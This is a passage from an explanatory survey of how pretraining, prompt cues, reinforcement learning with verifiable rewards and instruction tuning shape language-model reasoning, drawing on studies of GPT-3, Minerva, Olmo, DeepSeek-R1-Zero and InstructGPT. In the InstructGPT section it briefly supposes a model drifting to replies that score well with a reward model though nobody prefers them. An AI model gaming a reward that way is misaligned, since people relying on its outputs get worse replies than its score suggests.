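| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 did almost equally badly when they had to answer immediately, although GPT-3 was a hundred times larger. When given worked examples, however, GPT-3 solved 44.3% of the problems. Smaller GPT-3 models trained on the same text stayed below 7%, so size made the difference. Testing only immediate answers would have missed this effect.

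MultiArith dates from 2015, so some of its problems may have been in GPT-3's training text. But a model that had memorised the answers would not need to write out its working, and GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong when it didn't. The result is fairly strong evidence that training GPT-3 to predict human-written text at its scale produced some ability to reason in several steps, although it still failed on more than half of some easy problems.

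The last two rows show the effect of instruction training. With the phrase, text-davinci-001 scored more than twice as high as the original GPT-3, but with worked examples it scored lower than GPT-3. Its extra training seems to have made it more likely to write out steps, but did not seem to make the steps better. Its successor did far better on both tests, but OpenAI had trained it on different and more recent data, so the improvement has more than one possible cause.

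The wording of the phrase mattered less than its meaning. With text-davinci-002, starting the answer with "First," worked nearly as well, at 77.3%. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase.

### More prediction on mathematical text

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tests how much more a model can learn by prediction. It describes Minerva, a set of PaLM models of three sizes whose next-token training was continued on different text. About half of that text was web pages containing mathematics and most of the rest was scientific papers, all cleaned in a way that kept the formulas intact. Minerva received no rewards or human feedback, so it is a direct test of prediction-only training.

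"Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models" tested the Minerva models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics competition problems for school pupils, with four worked examples in the prompt. It also used majority voting, in which Minerva answered each question many times and the most common answer counted.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
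| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, a model more than 60 times its size. The largest Minerva's extra training used 26 billion tokens, about 3% of what PaLM had already trained on. This can be read as evidence that predicting text teaches mathematics when the text contains enough of it, but it is less encouraging for anyone who expects the same result from just adding parameters and ordinary web pages.

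Some of the gain may come from notation, because MATH writes its problems in the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. A model that has seen little of this code could fail without being bad at mathematics. But the 62-billion-parameter model also improved on GSM8K, which is written in plain words, from 33.0% to 52.4%. The largest model's GSM8K score rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%, so the new text helped most where PaLM was still weak.

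Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked for memorisation. They searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved with the most agreement between its attempts. They read the 250 closest passages and found none of the problems. They then changed the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems, and accuracy did not clearly drop. Twenty is a small sample, and changing the numbers does not rule out a memorised method, but the checks make it unlikely that Minerva was repeating memorised answers.

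A model can reach a correct answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning. In a review of solutions to 100 questions, this was true of an estimated 8% of correct answers overall and 30% at the hardest level.

### A cue of two tokens

Worked examples may teach the model part of the method, and even "step by step" is an instruction. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much smaller intervention, in which they fixed the first two tokens of the reply and let the model write the rest.

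The main experiments used Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI. The cue was a single token, made up of a full stop and a blank line, followed by the word "Okay". On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the cue raised the share of correct replies from 42% to 78%. A version of the model that the institute had trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, the same as its reinforcement-trained version.

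In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find the total number of students. In one reply without the cue, Olmo started a new line with "Answer" and immediately gave 1,002, which is wrong. With the cue, it worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1,251. The two-token cue is too short to convey how to handle fractions, so the model must have learned that in training.

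Wang and colleagues found the cues without using any correct answers. For each model, they listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that it was most likely to write. They then had it answer 30 practice problems 16 times with each opening and measured how much the answers disagreed, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of replies that gave answer a. If all 16 replies agree, H is 0 bits, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1 bit. Olmo averaged 1.46 bits without a cue and 0.44 bits with the winning cue. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, but it was a good guide. In a later test of 500 openings, with the answers graded for correctness, the chosen cue scored within about a point of the best.

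The method works only if the model already writes good openings some of the time. Without a cue, half of Olmo's correct replies began with the full stop and blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. This was partly an unintended effect of the prompt's formatting. The prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step, but it ended with a reminder to put the answer on its own line, and that reminder had no full stop. Olmo often added the full stop, started a new line and gave an answer straight away. The score of 42% therefore understates what the model could do with a better prompt. But the cue also helped when the prompt included four worked examples, raising the score from 38.8% to 67.5%.

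Replies with the cue were longer, averaging 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, so the gain might have come from extra computation. But Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced replies about twice as long as the cued ones and still scored lower than no cue at all. When they cut off all replies at the same length and marked what the model had written by then, the cued replies were more accurate from 1,000 tokens upwards. An unusual opening was not enough either, since ten random ones scored between 27% and 47%.

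In the team's own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued an opening written by the reinforcement-trained version. The reinforcement-trained version scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's opening. For problems of this difficulty, much of the benefit of the extra training came from better openings.

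### Making "chicken" a reasoning cue

To find out why "Okay" works, Wang and colleagues started from Olmo as it was at the end of pretraining and repeated its mid-training in a shortened form, with 10 billion tokens. One run used the original text, and another used the same text with every "okay" replaced by "chicken".

After training on the original text, replies that began with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time. In one case, the model made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of answering a question about factorising an expression. After training on the edited text, replies that began with "Chicken" were correct 37.2% of the time, about as often as those that began with "Okay". The model still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts. When the team made the same edit to the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training text, replies that began with "Chicken" were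 correct 76.9% of the time.

They could also make a cue stop working. In a third run, they kept the "chicken" edit and used "Okay," to introduce questions in short question-and-answer texts. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

Even an instruction can work through this kind of association. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, prompting with "Think duck duck goose" gave a score of 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step". A model's response to an instruction to reason is therefore weak evidence that it understands the instruction. But a link between "chicken" and careful working only starts the process, and the model still has to solve the problem.

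### What today's base models have read

"Okay" made a good cue because it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training text. A reasoning trace is a model's written record of working through a problem, including its doubts, mistakes and corrections. Almost all of Olmo's replies that started with "Okay" contained phrases used to check work, compared with 5% of those that started with "To", an opening more typical of textbook explanations.

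This makes the 78% hard to interpret as evidence for prediction-only training. Synthetic traces contain mistakes followed by corrections, which published human writing mostly lacks, and GPT-3 had no such source. If a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the traces, Olmo is only a borderline case of prediction-only training.

Renaming "okay" does not show how well Olmo would reason without the traces, because the edited text still contained them. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model. They raised the share of traces in its training text from 0.55% to 10% while holding the total at 2 billion tokens. The MATH-500 score rose from 19.3% to 25.1% with "Okay" as a cue, and from 5.4% to 9.5% without a cue. More traces evidently helped, but "Okay" was already a strong cue at the smaller share, and neither run left the traces out.

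Some evidence suggests that the ability does not depend entirely on reasoning traces in the training data. "Okay" already improved Olmo's accuracy before mid-training began, though web pages collected in recent years can contain text written by chatbots. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, too early for it to have learned from the published output of models like OpenAI's o1. Without examples, it rarely gave an answer that the marking program could recognise, and no cue the team tried helped much. With four worked examples, it solved 18.7% of MATH-500, but adding "Okay" lowered that to 15.3%, so the cue did not produce the large improvement seen in Olmo. Llama differs from Olmo in many other ways, so the traces may not fully explain the difference in results.

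The clearest evidence about what models learn from human-written text therefore still comes from GPT-3, PaLM and Minerva. Their results show that training large models to predict text can produce multi-step reasoning, but leave open whether the same training would have reached the scores of recent base models.

### Occasional and dependable success

Minerva could sometimes solve many problems that it usually got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 27.6% of MATH problems in a single attempt. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it reached the correct final answer at least once on 84.5%. Some of those answers came from luck rather than sound reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure would still be above 68% without them.

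Picking the most common answer raised this model's score to 43.4%, recovering part of the difference. This works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. For the remaining problems, someone would have to recognise a correct solution that the model seldom wrote, which is easy if a computer can check the answer but hard if nobody knows it.

The same gap explains most of the cue's effect on Olmo. The cue barely changed the share of MATH-500 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts (94.0% without it, 95.4% with it), but it almost doubled the chance of success on a single attempt.

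The cue helped less on harder problems. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, it raised Olmo's score from 12.0% to 23.3%, while the reinforcement-trained version scored 35.2%. With 16 attempts, the cued base model solved 56.6% of the questions at least once, compared with 68.6% for the reinforcement-trained version. The cued Qwen3-14B base model, however, scored 30.0% on a single attempt, slightly above the 26.6% of its reinforcement-trained version. Wang and colleagues trained that version themselves, for only 300 steps and on easier problems, so a longer run on harder problems might have put it ahead.

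## Experiments comparing pretraining with later training

If adding the word "Okay" is enough for a base model to solve most of a benchmark, the model must already have much of the ability that reinforcement learning seems to give it. Whether reinforcement learning also adds ability is harder to tell, because developers apply it to a pretrained model and seldom disclose all of that model's training data. Some evidence comes from testing large models before and after reinforcement learning, and some from small models that researchers trained from scratch on text they controlled.

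### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable and the failed ones less probable. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots' replies more pleasing to people, but Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that preferences are subjective, while a mathematical answer is right or wrong.

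DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used. For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one or, for a programming problem, runs the code on test cases. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Nothing checks the steps in between. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

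A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for the rest. If only one attempt is correct, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Other terms in DeepSeek's method limit how far each update can move the model and penalise it for drifting from a reference copy.

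### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text-only model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received no worked solutions after pretraining. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem gave 86.7%.

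The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with its base model and with DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base but more conventional post-training. The base model's AIME score in the table comes from the start of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Base model | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
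| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |

R1-Zero improved most on multi-step problems. It hardly improved on MMLU, and it got worse at following instructions. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek fixed these faults in the final R1 by fine-tuning on examples and rewarding helpful replies, while the AIME score stayed about the same, at 79.8%.

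Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of processor time. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives about 2.66 million hours for pretraining on the same type of processor. Reinforcement learning, which multiplied the AIME score by five, therefore used about 4% as much processor time as the pretraining it built on.

During training, R1-Zero's answers became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at around the same point, so the higher limit may account for part of that change.

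The model may have learned this style of reasoning during pretraining. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic text in the pretraining data, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the data included a significant amount of reasoning text. As a check, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, a later test, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's output, though these scores are far below R1-Zero's.

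The base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on AIME because the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek attributes the difference to size, but Qwen2-Math-7B also has only 7 billion parameters. Its extra mathematical training may have made up for its size, as Minerva's did.

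DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict text that a stronger one wrote. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning instead on 800,000 samples produced with R1. At this size, learning to predict those samples worked much better than learning from rewards. But a reward-trained model had written them, so the result doesn't show how much the smaller model could have learned from predicting human writing.

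### GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried the other approach in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which it described as scaling up unsupervised learning (pretraining) rather than reasoning. The GPT-4.5 scores below come from OpenAI's announcement, and the scores for the older GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 come from DeepSeek's supplement.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 79.2 |
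| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47.0 |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in mathematics, science and factual questions, and its mathematics score quadrupled. The bigger pretraining run evidently improved more than factual knowledge. But o1 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in mathematics, while GPT-4.5 did clearly better on factual questions. The two were close on science, which takes both knowledge and reasoning.

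The comparison cannot show how much scale alone contributed. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size, training text or computation. It had also fine-tuned the model and trained it on human feedback, so these are not a base model's scores. The two approaches also didn't get equal budgets, so the table doesn't show which uses computation better.

GPT-4.5 is also a poor guide to the larger pretraining runs that followed, because it came out a year before the losses of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster. Those losses don't show how well the new base models reason on their own, and the products built on these models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

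### Whether training only sharpens a model

R1-Zero's gains could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

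1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

A hypothetical base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 72%, so the trained model is far more useful. But with 100 attempts per problem, the expected share solved at least once falls from 99% to 80%, because the trained model can no longer solve 20 of the problems.

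Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

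Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but can make it lose some of the rarer ones. Wang and colleagues reported that token cues brought base models close to the scores of reinforcement-trained models, which fits this conclusion.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. Among the hardest school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound derivation. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. Programming showed the same pattern, and there a guess almost never passes every test. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Their evidence that the base model already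 finds the trained model's solutions probable is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

One cause is the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, and that these are the problems on which the model most needs to learn something new. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time.

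Taking the most common answer recovers few rare successes. With 64 attempts, it raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Reinforcement learning does better, but Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' scores on one attempt were still over 40 points below the share of problems their base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. They left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do.

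### Learning to combine skills

Lifan Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). Their models could already apply individual functions. After reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, they could also solve new combinations that the base model could not. For example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to double every letter, but need training to do one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a new skill, if learning to chain such steps counts as one.

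Other experiments suggest that this depends on practising combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough to learn to combine them.

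Even practice on combinations does not always work. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but it brought no improvement if the fine-tuning had included no chains, even though the models had every skill they needed. This is probably because a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward. The paper notes that its result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

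Pass@k can also hide what a model has learned. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those they had trained on, and produced trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models mastered shallow trees, which divide the work evenly, before deep ones, in which each step depends on the one before.

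### Arithmetic problems with a known training set

These disagreements are hard to settle with commercial models, because nobody outside the company knows which problems were in a model's pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this by generating all the text themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems about subjects such as zoos and schools. Each problem took 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

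After pretraining, the model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems of up to 10 operations, every copy scored higher with a single attempt, but none improved on pass@128, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both for that range and for problems of 15 to 20 operations, with a largest gain of 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not reliably extend the range of problems the model could solve.

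Zhang and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute are right about different cases. The mathematics and programming tests that Yue and colleagues used cover material that base models have read a lot about, which leaves little room for new solutions. Yuan and colleagues used tasks that pretraining had barely covered. Reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are hard for the model but it can occasionally solve them.

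A second experiment tested how much pretraining text about a subject a model needs. Pretraining included long problems in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths in both settings. The model did not learn to solve harder problems in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve them, including problems with 20 operations. The longer solutions often had a different structure from those it had seen in the first setting, so it was not just copying them with new nouns.

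More training on prediction can also produce some of the improvement in reasoning. With total computation fixed, Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone with a mixture of mid-training and reinforcement learning, both using problems of 11 to 14 operations. The mixture did 10.8% better on the hardest problems. Within the practised range, models scored best on a single attempt when they received mostly mid-training and a little reinforcement learning. On longer problems, a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better.

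### Chess models of different sizes

Developers also have to decide how much computation to spend on each stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied this with chess, because a program can check every move and small models can play reasonably well. Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens encoded each move: the piece, where it started, where it went and any special feature such as check.

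The models then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Shen and colleagues built the examples from continuations that a pretrained model had suggested, so the "reasoning" consisted entirely of chess moves. In the last stage, models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct. The main comparison covered models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each with reinforcement learning from several points in its pretraining. The results fitted a simple formula:

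score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

The score is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles solved in one attempt. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference value of C, and f(L) is the predicted score when C equals C₀. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to the predicted score.

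A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning. With the most reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between loss and score was 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Loss predicted scores less precisely before this training, which suggests that pretraining builds some ability that appears only after reinforcement learning.

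The best division of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the budget. On a small budget, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining, because a weak model gains little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When model size could also vary, the fitted formula put the best share at about 20% for the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best and 28% for the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. These shares are for success on one attempt. For success within 16 attempts, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

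Shen and colleagues also looked at how training changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These two effects partly cancel out, which helps explain why success within 16 attempts barely improved.

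A move with a probability just under 5% is rare but not new, since by the earlier formula it would almost certainly appear in 100 tries. But a puzzle may need several such moves. Three in a row at 5% each come up about once in 8,000 attempts, so 100 tries would solve the puzzle only 1.2% of the time. If training raises the probability of each move to 50%, a single attempt solves it one time in eight. Making individual moves more likely can therefore let a model solve puzzles that it almost never solved before, and whether that is a new ability depends on whether one judges by individual moves or whole solutions.

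### How far the small experiments carry over

The chess models were trained only on chess, so a lower loss nearly always meant better knowledge of the game. Most of the loss on web text has nothing to do with reasoning, so a lower loss there should be a weaker sign of better reasoning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern as in the chess models in a language model with 1 billion parameters, tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. But its pretraining text was also narrow, consisting mainly of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used even narrower pretraining text, made up entirely of problems of the kind used in the tests.

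The chess study was also small. It used at most around 10²⁰ operations for reinforcement learning, some 3,000 times less than GPT-3's pretraining. DeepSeek's failures with its smaller models show that results can change qualitatively with scale, so the exact percentages, whether 1% exposure to a subject or a 28% share of computation, are not a reliable guide for a frontier model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only about 4% as much processor time as its pretraining, but DeepSeek was not searching for the best split, so that figure neither confirms nor contradicts the chess result.

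The broader findings are more likely to hold, because results from large models agree with them. Reinforcement learning worked better for DeepSeek when the base model was stronger, and R1-Zero made its largest gains on problems that its base model solved only occasionally. These findings are close to the middle camp's position but go a little further, since training on problems at the edge of a model's ability can extend what it can do.

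### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to wait until prediction is finished, or use problems with known answers. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used ordinary text. The model stops at some point in a document, writes a chain of thought, and then predicts the next token. Its reward is

r = ln p(next token | text so far, thought) − ln p̄(next token | text so far)

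where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. Suppose that the text reads "The kettle began to" and continues with "boil". If the copy gives "boil" a probability of 0.25 and the model gives it 0.5 after thinking, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A thought that makes the prediction worse has a negative reward. The model writes several thoughts at each point, and training favours those that did better than their group's average, much as in DeepSeek's method.

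Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The new method raised the model's average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary prediction on the same text gave 30.9%. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, so they also matched the computation by giving ordinary prediction 35 times as much text. The new method still led by 5.3 points. It also worked on plain web pages, not just on text full of worked solutions.

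The gains were larger for a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after only 250 million tokens of such training. Much of this gain probably came from better use of knowledge the model already had, because its MMLU score rose from 54% to 79% and 250 million tokens seems too little text to teach it so many facts. Its average on mathematics rose by only 4 points, and its score on one competition test fell from 71% to 57%. After both versions had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the overall lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so later training would have supplied most of the gain anyway.

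This method combines text prediction with learning from rewards. It uses no human feedback, answer key or data beyond text, and it rewards the model only for better predictions of the next token. But unlike GPT-2 and GPT-3, the model learns by generating its own thoughts and favoring the useful ones.

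## Usefulness in deployed systems

A model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts has some ability, but it is of little use to a customer who receives a single answer. The hardest test of usefulness is whether a model is worth using in real work. GPT-2 failed this test for almost every job, GPT-3 passed it for some, and later systems passed it for many more after further training.

### From GPT-2 to a paid service

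Radford and colleagues considered GPT-2 far from usable in practice without further training, and its answers to factual questions help explain why. It got 4.1% of them right, compared with 1.0% for a trivial method that always gave the most common answer for each type of question, and 30% to 50% for systems that looked answers up in documents. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right.

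GPT-2's probabilities gave some indication of which answers to trust. Among the 1% of questions on which it was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. A system that answered only those questions would leave 99% unanswered and still get more than a third of its answers wrong. GPT-2 was more useful where mistakes did no harm. For example, nostalgebraist made it a core component of a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, where odd replies may even be part of the appeal.

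OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send a prompt and receive the model's continuation. Even people who admired the model had low expectations. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, dxu defended the GPT-3 paper but wrote that practical applications were "quite obviously" nonexistent so far.

Nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. Viable used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback, and Fable Studio used it to write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story. Algolia, a search company, used it to find the passage in a news archive that answered a reader's question. In tests on 2.1 million articles, Algolia reported precision of at least 91% and said it answered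 complex questions correctly four times as often as with BERT.

These figures come from companies promoting their products, but they suggest that GPT-3 could compete with specialised systems in some jobs. In most of these jobs, occasional mistakes were acceptable. A reader who gets the wrong news article can see the mistake, and a fictional character doesn't have to be accurate. OpenAI also reviewed every application before launch and required safeguards, such as limits on use or a person to check the output.

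GPT-3 sometimes continued a request instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives two examples. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none. Both are plausible continuations, since web pages contain lists of exercises and exam papers. GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. It also invented information in 41% of its replies to tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contained everything it needed.

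### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this with the help of about 40 contractors. They trained the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in three steps.

The contractors first wrote good replies to prompts, many of which OpenAI's customers had sent in. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This step still trains the model to predict the next token, but on text written for the purpose.

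For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies from the models. Ranking nine replies gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs, a separate model with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned to give each reply a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the reward model assigns a 73% probability that people will prefer A, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. When tested on contractors whose rankings it had not trained on, the model predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time. That is close to the limit, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

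In the last step, the fine-tuned model wrote replies to 31,000 prompts and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity it maximised was, in simplified form,

r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives its reply, p_old is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model that drifts too far can find replies that score well but that nobody would prefer. Reinforcement learning also made GPT-3 worse at some reading and translation benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of that loss by mixing in ordinary prediction of GPT-3's pretraining text.

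The contractors then compared replies to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of replies, about half as often as GPT-3.

The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Customers had written the other prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, so those prompts might have favoured it. New contractors, who had supplied no training data, also had similar preferences.

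### Whether the training added ability

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It bases this mainly on the small amount of training, which took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. The full process for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

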